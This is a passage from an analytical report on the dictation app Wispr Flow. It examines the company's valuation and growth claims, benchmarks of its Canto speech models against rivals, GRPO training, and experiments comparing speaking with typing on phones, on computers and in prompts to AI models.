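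A high voice share also doesn't show that people type less. Someone who types 600 words a day might start dictating 1,500 words a day of instructions to an AI model while typing as much as before. Voice would then account for 71% of that person's text without having replaced any typing. This is plausible because people tend to say more than they would write. To show that speech is replacing the keyboard, Wispr would have to report how much people typed before and after they started using Flow.

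The measure also leaves out any text that Flow can't track. Someone who dictates on a laptop and types on a phone without the app could appear to have nearly given up the keyboard. TechCrunch's November report included a similar claim that the average user wrote more than half of their characters through Flow after three months. Both this claim and Forerunner's cover only people who chose to install a dictation app, so they can't show what everyone else would do.

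### Growth from a small base

Michael Ashley Schulman, a partner at the wealth management firm Cerity Partners, told Reuters that "the value may be there if the growth rate survives", Outlook Business reported. But he called triple-digit quarterly growth off a small base "the easiest number in venture capital to generate for a few quarters". He added that keeping it up is hardest once a company needs customers beyond the early adopters.

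Annual revenue of $3.8 million requires only about 26,000 subscribers at the Pro price. If revenue grew 39-fold each year for two years, it would reach $5.8 billion and require 40 million subscribers. Growth will almost certainly slow well before then, and the valuation depends on how sharply it slows.

In the least flattering row of the table, revenue is $50 million and the valuation is 40 times that. For the multiple to fall to 10 at the same valuation, revenue has to quadruple. That would take four and a half months at 150% growth a quarter, or between six and seven months at 88%, the rate at which the word count grew in the autumn. At 20% a quarter, which would still more than double revenue every year, it would take nearly two years. An investor who can wait doesn't need anything like the current rate, but does need growth to stay fast after the enthusiasts have signed up.

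Wispr's investors answer that the company has spent unusually little to grow. Forerunner attributes 90% of the growth to word of mouth, with almost no paid advertising. At Acrew, half the team took up Flow after one sceptic tried it. Rosenthal and colleagues also note that Wispr has hired a chief revenue officer who built up sales to large companies at Watershed and Procore. If Wispr grew this much without a real sales force, it could win many more customers with one.

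That answer is reasonable but limited. People recommend software mostly to people like themselves, and venture capitalists who write all day and have offices to whisper in are close to ideal users. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether an accountant in an open-plan office would want the product. Deedy Das, a principal at Menlo, acknowledged another difficulty in a post that Carey quotes. Das wrote that software is "easier to replicate than ever before", so companies selling apps have to get product quality, growth, retention and sales right together. Das meant this as praise for companies that manage it, but Wispr could fall short on any of the four.

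At least one other company has grown about this fast from a larger base. Higgsfield, an AI video company, raised $400 million the day before Wispr's announcement, after its annualised revenue had risen from $20 million to $700 million in a year, according to The Next Web. That is 35-fold growth, close to what Wispr reports, from a starting point that was probably several times higher. Even so, The Next Web described both rounds as ones that "price a trajectory rather than a business".

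### Other voice companies

The Next Web says investors are really measuring Wispr against ElevenLabs, which is best known for generating artificial voices. It puts ElevenLabs' revenue at roughly $600 million, three times the highest figure in the table above and 12 times the lowest. If Wispr reached that revenue, its August investors would have paid about 3.3 times as much, a low price for a company still growing quickly. The comparison is limited because ElevenLabs mostly turns text into speech, and demand for artificial voices is little guide to whether people will give up typing.

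Otter.ai is closer to Wispr, since it sells transcription to office workers. Sacra's *Wispr real-time dictation across apps* estimates that Otter's annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million by March 2025. In October 2026, Otter reported more than 40 million users and raised $320 million from General Catalyst's Customer Value Fund. Dina describes the deal as growth financing and gives no valuation, so it provides no share price to compare with Wispr's.

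Otter's figures show how little revenue a large user base can bring in. Dividing its 2025 revenue by its 2026 user count gives $2.50 per user a year. Revenue has presumably grown since then, but even if it has doubled, the result is only $5. If Wispr had five million users, it would need an average of $20 a year from each to reach $100 million. It would have to persuade a much larger share of its users to pay than Otter does, or charge paying users much more. That is possible for an app people use all day, but it means the price depends heavily on the claims about retention and habit.

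Granola, the notetaking company that added dictation in October, is more a threat to Wispr's revenue than a guide to its value. It offers unlimited dictation for free, and Mehta thinks basic dictation in general might eventually be free. The subscriber numbers in the table are based on people continuing to pay $144 a year. If competition forced Wispr to halve that price, it would need twice as many subscribers for the same revenue.

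No later share sale has set a new valuation for Wispr. GetLatka's page, last updated on 7 October, still lists $2 billion but dates the figure to May 2026, when news of the talks leaked. That valuation reflects what investors were willing to pay before Granola made dictation free and Wispr published its 100-billion-word total.

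## Tests of how accurately the software hears speech

Flow is worth paying for only if it leaves users less to correct than a free alternative would. It can make mistakes when it recognizes speech or when it edits the transcript, but most published tests cover only recognition.

### How testers count errors

The standard measure is word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a correct one made by a person and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

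word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If someone says "Ask Joan to move the call to noon" and the software writes "Ask John to move call to noon today", it has substituted "John" for "Joan", left out "the" and added "today". Three errors in eight spoken words is an error rate of 37.5%.

Very short dictations produce extreme scores. If someone says only "Thursday" and the software writes "thirsty", the word error rate is 100%. If it writes "third day", the rate is 200%, because the extra word counts as a second error.

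A message with a low error rate can still be unfit to send, because the formula weights all words equally. Few readers would notice the missing "the" in the example, but "John" names the wrong person. In a 100-word message, writing "can" for "can't" adds one percentage point to the error rate and reverses the meaning.

The problem is larger with specialist terms. *A Dataset for Evaluating ASR on Specialized Vocabulary* (2026) reports separate error rates for jargon and ordinary words, using versions of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech recognition model. On the hardest recordings, the error rate was 88–90% for jargon but as low as 6–19% for everything else. If one word in 20 were jargon, rates of 90% and 6% would average about 10%, which would hide the fact that nearly every technical term was wrong. Supplying the correct terms in advance cut the jargon error rate by 50 to 70 percentage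 points. Flow's personal dictionary is meant to help in the same way.

Testers also have to decide whether the correct transcript should include filler words such as "um". If it does, software that removes them scores lower, even though most people who dictate want them removed. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* describes a "verbatim" setting that keeps filler words and false starts and a "clean" setting that removes them.

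### What Wispr claimed and what it tested

When Wispr Flow announced the round in August, it said its new speech model, Canto, would reduce errors in the hardest conditions, with background noise, wind, heavy accents or music, from more than 30% of words to between 5% and 10%. It also described this as a more than fourfold cut, but a new rate of 10% fits that description only if the old rate was above 40%. Carey noted that Wispr had not disclosed its method, including the languages, audio conditions and comparison models behind the figures.

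Wispr published a fuller study on 17 September, the day it announced that Canto was running for all users. It drew its main test set at random from English dictations in many apps, with about 10 hours of speech from more than 2,300 people, or roughly 15 seconds per person. It compared Canto with models from Google and OpenAI, and from AssemblyAI and Deepgram, which sell speech recognition to developers.

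A second set of three hours focused on audio likely to cause mistakes: nearby conversation, music, traffic, wind, whispering, distant microphones and dictations of only one or two words. Wispr also ran three public test sets. LibriSpeech comes from audiobooks, while FLEURS and Common Voice consist mainly of people reading prepared sentences.

| Test | Canto's position |
|---|---|
| Everyday Flow dictations | First |
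| Challenge set, overall | Second, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Challenge set, noisy audio | Behind Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Challenge set, quiet or distant speech | Tied for first |
| Challenge set, one or two words | Tied for first |
| LibriSpeech | Tied for first |
| FLEURS and Common Voice | Competitive, but not first |

Wispr considers Gemini 3.1 Pro too large and slow for live dictation, and Canto beat the other real-time models on the challenge set. Speed matters to users who expect text within a second. But Google already had a model that transcribed noisy speech more accurately than Canto, and noise was where Wispr had promised the most dramatic improvement.

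These rankings don't confirm the August claim. That claim compared Flow before and after Canto, whereas the study compared Canto with rivals, and Wispr doesn't name Flow's previous speech model among them. Heavy accents, which were part of the August claim, aren't among the conditions Wispr lists for the challenge set. The rankings also don't establish Canto's error rate, which could have been 5% or 20% as long as the other real-time models did worse.

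An exact error rate for everyday English came out in November, when Wispr introduced Canto-2, the successor to Canto. TecStudio's *Wispr Flow lança modelo Canto-2 e reduz erros de ditado* (2026) reports that errors fell from 3.2% of words with the first model to 2.7% with Canto-2. Wispr measured this on a random sample of real dictations, possibly the September set. Ten hours of speech contains roughly 90,000 words, and a half-point difference across that many words is unlikely to be due to chance. But the first model's 3.2% rate on ordinary dictation is little guide to its accuracy on a windy street.

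### How Wispr trained Canto

Canto began as a model pretrained on millions of hours of speech and text, from which it learned general patterns in sounds and language. Wispr then taught it transcription through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model receives a recording with a reference transcript and learns to predict the transcript one step at a time. Each prediction is corrected separately, so the model gets no feedback on the quality of the finished transcript.

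Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback. The model writes several transcripts of the same recording, a program scores each one against the reference, and training makes the better ones more likely. Wispr used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which judges each transcript against the others in its group. In the method's standard form, a transcript's advantage is

A = (r − m) ÷ s

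where r is the transcript's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Take the sentence about Joan again and let the reward be one minus the word error rate. Four candidate transcripts might score as follows:

| Candidate transcript | Errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Joan to move the call to noon | 0 | 1.000 | +1.34 |
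| Ask John to move the call to noon | 1 | 0.875 | +0.45 |
| Ask John to move call to noon | 2 | 0.750 | −0.45 |
| Ask John to move call to noon today | 3 | 0.625 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The first transcript's reward of 1 is therefore (1 − 0.8125) ÷ 0.14, or about 1.34, standard deviations above the mean. Training then raises the probability of the first two transcripts and lowers that of the last two.

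The second transcript names the wrong person but still gets a positive advantage because it is better than the group's average. A transcript that got Joan's name right and left out only "the" would get the same reward. A model trained this way learns to make fewer mistakes but doesn't learn which ones matter, unless the developer gives names more weight in the reward.

If all four candidates were identical, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the recording. Difficult recordings produce varied guesses, so they are the most useful at this stage, if someone has transcribed them correctly. Wispr has an unusual supply of these recordings because people use Flow in cars and open offices.

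The method gives Wispr little protection from competitors. In *whisper-tiny-grpo*, wrice describes training the smallest version of Whisper with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using word error rate as the reward and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *FunAudio-ASR Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes a large speech recognition system that also uses reinforcement learning. It warns that systems built on language models are prone to hallucinating words nobody spoke. Wispr acknowledges that speech researchers have long trained models on complete transcripts. Any lasting advantage Canto has probably comes from the recordings.

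### An advantage on home ground

Wispr designed the September study with some care. No speaker in the test set had contributed to the training data, so Canto couldn't score well just by having learned particular voices. The main sample was random and included thousands of people. Wispr also published the results in which Canto lost.

The sample still favoured Canto. The recordings came from Flow users who had agreed to let Wispr use their data to evaluate and improve its models. Training on dictations like these exposes a model to the same kinds of microphones, messages and vocabulary as the test, even if the speakers are new. The competing models lacked that exposure. This advantage could explain Canto's weaker results on FLEURS and Common Voice, though Wispr's own explanation, that people dictate differently from how they read aloud, fits equally well.

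Testing on Flow dictations is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use Flow, since that is what the model will have to transcribe. It is less useful for judging whether Wispr has better technology than Google. The sample also can't represent people who tried Flow and left because it misheard them. A disproportionate number of them probably had accents or workplaces that Flow handled badly.

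Later tests may also include few corporate users. According to Wispr's *What's new* (2026), model training has been off since 2 October for every member of an organisation on a Growth or Enterprise plan, and members can't turn it back on. Companies will welcome this, but Wispr will learn less from the customers it most wants to win.

Wispr chose the competitors, the recordings and the scoring. A company is more likely to publish a test that its product wins, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

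### Tests by competitors and outsiders

Superwhisper, which sells a rival dictation app, has tested Flow on eight public sets of recordings. According to Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026), its testers played the recordings through the Flow app with the cleanup step switched off, so that they could compare the output with a word-for-word transcript. They tested most of the other companies' models through developer interfaces.

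| Model | Average word error rate | Custom names recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Superwhisper S1 Voice | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.5% | 91.0% |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 7.8% | 90.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 8.2% | 87.6% |
| Wispr Flow | 8.7% | 62.5% |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 10.1% | 83.3% |

Superwhisper and Wispr each ran a test in which their own model came first. The accuracy runs for Flow date from 3 August, six weeks before Wispr announced Canto's general release, so they mostly measure the old software.

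That timing makes the results useful for checking the August claim. Superwhisper's *Wispr Flow (raw)* (2026) gives Flow's error rate on each set: 3.5% on the harder half of LibriSpeech, 11.0% on unscripted English from Common Voice, 10.6% on recordings of meetings where people talked over one another far from the microphone, and 16.2%, the worst result, on earnings calls. Even before Canto, Flow's error rate stayed well below 30% on audio most people would call difficult. Wispr's figure of more than 30% could still be accurate, but only for worse recordings than these, and nobody outside the company knows how common those are.

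Superwhisper also measured a typical wait of 1.28 seconds for Flow's text in late August, while Garg's target was 0.7 seconds. The test clips were 8 to 15 seconds long, about the length of an ordinary dictation, so unusually long recordings probably don't explain the difference.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that doesn't sell a dictation app, compares the accuracy of speech models. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had the lowest error rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9% and Mistral's Voxtral Small at 3.0%. Google had not specifically trained Gemini for transcription. Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 4.2%, and several models from large companies were near 6%.

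Scribe v2 made errors in 2.3% of words in this test and 7.5% in Superwhisper's. At least part of that difference comes from the recordings, so Canto's 3.2% can't be fairly compared with other models' scores unless they were tested on the same audio and scored by the same rules.

A public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, could provide a test of the software's accuracy. Wispr ran the Canto-2 model on the ranking's multilingual test and calculated that its score would have placed it third on 9 November. TecStudio notes that the ranking still didn't officially include Canto-2 on 25 November.

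Flow's most relevant competitor on price may be the free software already on the user's device. *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (Inscribe, 2026) tested the speech recognition that Apple offers app developers in iOS 26 and macOS 26. Inscribe makes an app that includes Apple's models and Whisper, and it published every transcript so others could check its scores. Apple's new system got 2.12% of words wrong on the clean half of LibriSpeech and 4.56% on the harder half, compared with 9.02% and 16.25% for the system it replaced.

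On the harder half, Apple's system was about one percentage point less accurate than Flow was in Superwhisper's test. The comparison is rough because the two testers may have treated punctuation or numbers differently. It also covers only audiobooks, which make most systems look better than they are. But if Apple can recognise clear speech this well on the user's own computer, a Flow subscriber is paying mainly for editing and better handling of messy speech and names.

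### Noise, accents and mixed languages

Every system in these tests still made more errors on noisy or spontaneous speech than on clear reading. Apple's error rate more than doubled from the clean half of LibriSpeech to the harder half, and Flow's roughly tripled from the harder half to the meetings. Dictation can still be useful at a quiet desk, but these results matter for the claim that people will speak to their devices everywhere, because noise is hard to avoid on a street or a train.

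There is less evidence on accents. Flow's error rate was 3.8% on volunteers reading sentences in Australian English and 8.6% on earnings calls with accents from around the world. The calls also contain financial jargon and company names, so accent explains only part of the gap. Wispr's *Why supporting 100 languages is hard (and why we’re doing it anyway)* describes a more basic failure, in which a strong accent leads a model to identify the wrong language. The error rate on that dictation could then approach 100%, which an average over many speakers would hide.

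In August Wispr also promised better handling of people who change language mid-sentence. The September study couldn't test this because all its recordings were in English. In November Wispr published results for 14 languages, in which the average error rate fell from 9.9% with the first Canto to 6.3% with Canto-2. The first Canto's average was about three times its rate for English, which suggests that Flow had been noticeably worse in other languages. These averages don't show how well Flow handles a change of language mid-sentence.

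Scoring mixed speech is also difficult. Hindi speakers usually write Hindi in the Devanagari script, but they often prefer the Latin alphabet for Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English. If software recognised every word but wrote the Hindi ones in Devanagari, a strict comparison with a Latin-script transcript would count every Hindi word as wrong. The user would probably agree with the low score, since the message would look wrong to a friend. Like Wispr, Microsoft is pursuing these users, and it advertises support for both Hinglish and Spanglish, a blend of Spanish and English.

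### Names

Names and technical terms are a clearer weakness. Before Canto's release, Flow recognised 62.5% of the custom names in Superwhisper's test, while every other model in the table recognised at least 83%. Supplying a list of expected names may even have made Flow less accurate. Its error rate on the earnings calls was 8.6% without a list and 16.2% with one, although the two sets may not contain exactly the same clips.

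Wispr's announcement of Canto-2, reproduced in Releasebot's *Wispr Flow Release Notes* (2026), describes a problem that could produce such a result. Wispr says a model taught a user's names tends to start transcribing them where nobody said them. If a user has a colleague called Carrie, "carry this over" might become "Carrie this over". Wispr reports that Canto-2 gets 69% of the hardest names and terms right, up from 41%, without wrongly inserting them any more often. It also got 92% of the easier ones right with 1,000 terms in the dictionary.

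The improvement on hard names could matter more to users than the fall in the overall English error rate from 3.2% to 2.7%. An otherwise flawless message with one hard name would need a correction 59% of the time with the first Canto and 31% of the time with Canto-2. Wispr has written that a fall in speech recognition error rates from 3% to 2% hardly helped on its difficult test sets, because the audio was inherently ambiguous.

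### The zero-edit rate

The zero-edit rate counts the dictations that users leave unchanged, so it reflects the language model's editing as well as the speech recognition. That editing can introduce mistakes. In June 2026 Wispr acknowledged that some dictations had been going to older models, one of which changed words too aggressively. In July it traced recent accuracy problems mainly to an overactive cleanup setting. Neither Canto's word error rate nor Superwhisper's test with cleanup switched off would detect such faults.

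Forerunner reports a zero-edit rate of more than 85% for Flow, against 10% for what it calls "the previous comparison". It doesn't name the product that scored 10% or explain how either rate was measured.

The 85% figure is surprisingly high for a recogniser that gets about 3% of words wrong. If errors were independent, an error rate of 3.2% would leave 85% of five-word dictations flawless, but only 27% of 40-word dictations, which take about 15 seconds to say. For 85% of 40-word dictations to be flawless, the error rate would have to be about 0.4%.

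Several things could reconcile the figures. Many dictations are probably short replies. Errors also cluster, so a few bad recordings may contain a large share of them, and the language model can repair some mistakes from context. People may simply leave other errors uncorrected. Someone dictating instructions to an AI model has little reason to fix a wrong word if it doesn't change the model's response, and someone in a hurry may not notice it. A zero-edit rate counts these dictations as successes. It also counts accurate dictations as failures when people edit them because they changed their minds.

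The measure is therefore a better guide to user satisfaction than to accuracy. Satisfaction is arguably the right thing to measure for a paid product. But no one could compare Wispr's rate with a competitor's until Wispr explained how it treats text that users delete and retype, or correct after moving to another app.

In August Wispr expected Canto to reduce the number of dictations that need editing by 30–35% in everyday use. If 85% needed no editing before, that share would rise to about 90%. A person who dictates 40 messages a day would then correct about four instead of six.

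An 85% zero-edit rate is compatible with a 30% word error rate in noise because most dictation takes place in better conditions. Suppose 5 of every 100 dictations are made in heavy noise and all 5 need editing. An 85% zero-edit rate means 15 of the 100 need editing, so the other 10 come from the 95 made in better conditions, where nearly nine in ten need no changes.

The same example shows why a large improvement in accuracy in noisy conditions might do little for the overall rate of edits. If the error rate in noise fell from 30% to 7.5%, about a fifth of 20-word dictations made in noise would have no errors, again treating errors as independent. That would spare users only one edit in every 100 dictations overall. Most of the promised reduction from 15 edits to 10 would have to come from ordinary conditions, where software from Apple, Google and the other competitors already makes few mistakes.

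## Experiments that compare speaking with typing

A dictation app saves time only if speaking and correcting a message takes less time than typing it. In experiments with recent software, people copy a short text about three times as fast by speaking it as by typing it. The advantage is smaller when they have to think of the words themselves.

### Copying text on a phone

Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, had 48 university students, half working in English and half in Mandarin, copy phrases on an iPhone. In a quiet room, each student typed 50 phrases and dictated 50. Deep Speech 2, a system made by the Chinese company Baidu, recognised the speech. The students could fix its mistakes by voice or on the phone's keyboard, and nearly always chose the keyboard.

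| | Speaking | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in English, words per minute | 153 | 52 |
| Speed in Mandarin, words per minute | 123 | 43 |
| Errors left in the English text | 0.55% | 0.35% |
| Errors left in the Mandarin text | 2.06% | 1.22% |

Speech was 2.9 times as fast as typing in both languages, including time spent on corrections, but the finished text had slightly more mistakes. The students also rated speaking as less work.

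Ruan and colleagues call this an upper bound. Their English phrases averaged 28 characters, or five to six words, and had no punctuation. Timing started at the first sound or keystroke, so it excluded the second or two that many students hesitated before speaking. Two of the five authors worked for Baidu at the time.

But the students typed unusually fast. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues measured an average of 36 words per minute among 37,370 volunteers copying text on phones. Speaking at 153 words per minute is 4.2 times as fast.

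### Typing on a computer, and the marketing claims

People type faster on computers. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues asked volunteers on a typing-test website to copy 15 sentences each. The 168,960 people in the final sample averaged 52 words per minute, but the slowest tenth typed fewer than 26 and the fastest tenth more than 78. Speaking at 153 words per minute would be almost six times as fast as typing at 26, but less than twice as fast as typing at 78.

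The average typing speed for the whole population may be lower. These volunteers were interested in their typing, 72% had taken a typing course, and more than half of those who started the test didn't finish it. Wispr's customers, many of whom write for a living, may well type faster than average too.

Wispr advertises Flow as "4x faster" than typing. That is about right for an average typist on a phone, if the software makes few mistakes. On a computer, someone who types 50 words per minute would have to speak at 200 and correct nothing to be four times faster.

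Forerunner's "10+ orders of magnitude" is wrong, since a threefold gain is about half of one order of magnitude. Forerunner also wrote that dictation "saves hours every day". Someone who types at 50 words per minute and speaks at 150 saves 0.8 seconds a word, not counting time spent on corrections. That person would have to dictate 9,000 words a day to save two hours, and would save about 13 minutes by dictating 1,000.

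### When corrections took longer than dictation

People in the industry made similar claims a generation ago, promising 140 words per minute by voice, more than three times the average typing speed (Larson and Mowatt, *Speech Error Correction*, 2003). This was a reasonable estimate of how fast people talk, but it left out the time spent fixing mistakes.

In 1999 Karat and colleagues at IBM tested three commercial dictation programs against the keyboard. Larson and Mowatt report that people copying text typed 32.5 correct words per minute, while new users of dictation managed 13.6 and those who practised for weeks reached 25.1. According to Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, the fastest speakers talked at 107 words per minute, but corrections brought them down to about 25.

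Correcting by voice was the main problem. People usually repeated the misheard word, which worked less than half the time. The programs also confused commands with dictation, so an attempt to select a word could insert the word "select" into the text. About a third of all corrections fixed problems that earlier corrections had caused.

Larson and Mowatt, who worked at Microsoft, tested dictation with 12 people. Dictating a paragraph of about 90 words took 53 seconds on average, and correcting it took 544. They deliberately used a poor microphone to produce more errors, so the correction time is inflated. The comparison between correction methods is more useful. Correction took 1,029 seconds with voice commands but 314 with an on-screen keyboard.

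In Ruan and colleagues' 2016 experiment, students spent only 8.5% of their time on corrections. Better speech recognition has removed much of the old objection that dictation takes too long to correct, at least for short, simple phrases in a quiet room.

### The break-even error rate

How many mistakes a dictation app can make before typing becomes faster depends on how long each one takes to fix. Take a message of 200 words as an illustration. Typing it at 50 words per minute takes 240 seconds, and speaking it at 150 takes 80. If each wrong word costs 8 seconds, the time for dictation is

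total seconds = 80 + (200 × word error rate × 8)

At an error rate of 5%, there are 10 mistakes and dictation takes 160 seconds in total, a third less than typing. At 10%, it takes 240 seconds, the same as typing. At 30%, the level Wispr has cited for Flow in the worst conditions before Canto, it takes 560 seconds, more than twice as long as typing. At Canto's 3.2% for everyday English, it takes about 131 seconds, which makes speech 1.8 times as fast as typing.

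These totals leave out the time needed to look for mistakes. Participants in the IBM study usually knew when they had mistyped something, but were much less sure of noticing a speech error, so they had to watch the screen or proofread afterwards. Bailey, who collected research on how fast people work with computers, puts proofreading on a screen at about 180 words per minute, or 67 seconds for this message.

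| Typing speed, words per minute | Break-even error rate | Break-even if the speaker also proofreads |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (average on a phone) | 16% | 12% |
| 50 (about average on a computer) | 10% | 6% |
| 78 (fastest tenth on a computer) | 5% | Less than 1% |

The last column puts speech at a disadvantage because it leaves out any time typists spend rereading their messages. The 8 seconds are also a guess, and a fast typist would probably need less. Still, skipping the proofreading saves as much time in this example as cutting the error rate by four percentage points. Users who trust the software enough to send messages without checking them may therefore save more time than they would from a small improvement in accuracy.

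Dictation saves little time on very short messages. Three words take 3.6 seconds to type and 1.2 seconds to say, but the 1.28-second wait that Superwhisper measured for Flow would cancel about half of the 2.4 seconds saved.

### Composing instead of copying

Researchers like copying tasks because everyone enters the same words and mistakes are easy to count, but people seldom dictate something that is already written. Bailey reports that new users of dictation in the IBM study composed at 8 words per minute, compared with 19 with a keyboard.

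Poor recognition was only one cause of slow dictation. In *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*, Murray, Arnott and colleagues used a human stenographer to simulate dictation software. People still composed at just 7.9 words per minute, and only 38% of the words they spoke reached the final document. The simulated system's primitive editing commands may explain part of the slowness, but the discarded words suggest that people were also working out what to say as they spoke.

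*Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) is the best direct comparison of copying and composing with more modern software. The researchers showed 28 people sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and asked for a short sentence that connected them. At least a day later, the same people copied sentences from the first session, including some of their own. Participants used a Google phone with its standard keyboard and speech recognition.

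| Average seconds per sentence | Before starting | Entering and correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by speech | 1.82 | 7.43 | 9.25 |
| Copying by typing | 1.15 | 15.77 | 16.92 |
| Composing by speech | 10.96 | 9.84 | 20.80 |
| Composing by typing | 5.28 | 23.91 | 29.19 |

Speech cut total time compared with typing by 45% for copying but only 29% for composing. People who composed aloud spent twice as long preparing, but they saved more than that extra time once they began.

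In this experiment, composing by speech was 3.3 times as fast as typing (117 words per minute against 35) when timed from the start of entry, and 1.4 times as fast when timed from the moment the pictures appeared. The second figure is closer to what a user would experience, though inventing a story about a boy, a boat and a cat may take more thought per word than telling a colleague about a delay. Of the 28 participants, 19 had never used dictation or had tried it only once or twice.

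All but one participant preferred speech for copying. For composing, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred speech, even though speech was faster. Several said typing let them edit as they went, and some felt their typed sentences were more creative. Others found it awkward to talk to a phone, even with only the experimenter in the room.

### Does speaking compete with thinking?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had predicted this kind of difficulty in *The Limits of Speech Recognition* (2000). He argued that speaking uses the same short-term and working memory that people need for solving problems. Moving the hands relies on other parts of the brain, so people can type and think at the same time more easily than they can talk and think.

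In *Speech versus mouse commands for word processing* (1993), Karl, Pettey and Shneiderman had 16 people edit documents using either a mouse or spoken commands. Speech cut the average task time by 18.7%. In one task, people had to memorise mathematical symbols, move down a page and type them. But those who said "page down" kept scrolling back to look at the symbols again, apparently because speaking the command had disrupted their memory of them.

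This is weak evidence about dictation, because a person dictating says the sentence they are thinking about rather than a command unrelated to what they are trying to remember. Composing a sentence also presumably uses verbal memory even when the person types it.

Shneiderman also cited the IBM study, in which composing instead of copying added more time for people using speech (about three seconds a word) than for people typing (just over one second). But speech and typing both slowed by a little over 40%. If speaking interfered with thinking much more than typing does, speech should have lost a larger share of its speed.

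Foley and colleagues' results give Shneiderman's view mixed support. Preparation time doubled, and participants said they had to plan a sentence before speaking it. But they finished sooner when composing by speech and didn't rate it as significantly more mentally demanding than typing, though 28 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in mental demand. In an experiment by Rzepka and colleagues (2022), people who searched for information by voice reported less mental effort than those who typed, though the result depended on how specific their goal was.

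Flow might reduce the need to plan, because it removes false starts and follows speakers' corrections when they change their minds. None of the experiments above timed people using software that edits their speech this way.

### Spoken prompts to AI models

*Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test of Menlo's argument because it studied instructions to an AI model. In a programming course at the University of Auckland, 919 students described small programs in ordinary language and an AI model wrote the code. They could type or speak each prompt, and could edit the transcript of a spoken prompt before sending it.

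| Share whose first prompt produced working code | Typed | Spoken, sent unedited | Spoken, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting negative numbers | 52% | 35% | 38% |
| Adding up even numbers | 58% | 38% | 50% |
| Finding the last zero in a list | 36% | 31% | 26% |

Unedited spoken prompts did significantly worse than typed ones on the first two problems. Riegel and colleagues suggest that students who edit their transcripts may do as well as those who type, because the difference between those groups wasn't statistically significant. But only 26 to 35 students edited a spoken first prompt on each problem, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. On the first problem, those students also did hardly better than the ones who left their transcripts unedited.

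The students also chose their own method, and 88.5% only typed. Those who spoke may have been weaker programmers or more curious. The transcription software was an older version of Whisper with no instruction to expect programming terms. Nearly everyone eventually solved each problem. The study therefore provides modest evidence against raw transcripts and little evidence about Flow.

In written comments, students mostly said that speaking hurt their planning. One wrote that the bottleneck was "my thought speed", not typing speed. A minority found that speaking helped, including a student who thought more about what the code needed to do when speaking than when writing. Another liked to speak a rough idea and then tidy it by typing.

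Unedited spoken prompts were 7% to 21% longer than typed ones. *Talk Me Through It* (2026), a paper on making charts by voice, cites some earlier studies in which spoken queries were wordier and others with no significant difference. In five studies of Google searches described by Knowledge at Wharton, the researcher Melumad found that speaking also changed the content of the queries, which can change the search results.

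To isolate the effect of wording, *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) used no human speakers. A language model rewrote test questions as someone might say them, then as a dictation tool might clean them up. The researchers also added realistic typing errors to the original questions. Five small AI models answered every version.

| Change to the question | Relative loss of accuracy |
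|---|---|
| Typing errors, average of six kinds | 3.0% |
| Conversational wording | 7.4% |
| Conversational wording with "ums" removed | 7.6% |
| Conversational wording, tidied up | 7.0–8.1% |
| Conversational wording, compressed | 24.1% |

Tidying the speech barely helped the models, and compressing it made them much less accurate. Compression changed the meaning of some questions, but the loss was still 14.9% excluding those questions. Speech and typing produced different results in arithmetic and programming, where the model had to construct an answer, but not in multiple-choice tests. Letting a model reason for longer recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors, but none of the accuracy lost to spoken wording.

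This supports Crook's view that editing adds little when the reader is an AI model, but it is less favorable to Crook's claim that natural speech makes a better prompt. However, every version started from a complete exam question, so the speaker had no chance to add useful background that a typist would have left out. The models were also far weaker than those most Flow subscribers are likely to use, and Flow's editing may be better than the small model's rewriting. A fair test would give people a real task, randomly assign them to speak or type, and compare the results from a current model.

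*Do What I Say* (2026) compares spoken and written instructions across nine tasks, using models that take in sound directly, the kind Wispr's lab would like. In some languages, models that could do a task from written instructions performed poorly when the instructions were spoken. The difference was small for tasks that required the model to produce speech.

### Speaking requests and reading replies

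Speech is a slow way to receive an answer, even if it is the faster way to give an instruction. Bailey puts average reading speed at 250 to 300 words per minute and comfortable listening speed at 150 to 160. Speeding up a recording to 210 words per minute doesn't reduce comprehension, but that is still slower than reading.

Speaking a 200-word request and reading a 200-word reply would take about two minutes, not counting corrections or the model's processing time. Typing the request and listening to the reply would take more than five. The difference supports the Wispr lab's advice not to make spoken replies the default.

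Korkmaz and colleagues (2024) had participants try all four combinations of speaking or typing to a virtual character and hearing or reading its replies. According to Riegel and colleagues' summary, speaking and reading could be very efficient, but participants preferred to type and read because it gave them more control.

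## How people use voice input in practice

In most of the speed experiments, the researchers decided who would speak and who would type. When people can choose, they don't always use the faster method. In a study by Riegel and colleagues, programming students in Auckland could speak or type each prompt, and only about one in nine ever used the microphone.

### What counts as using voice

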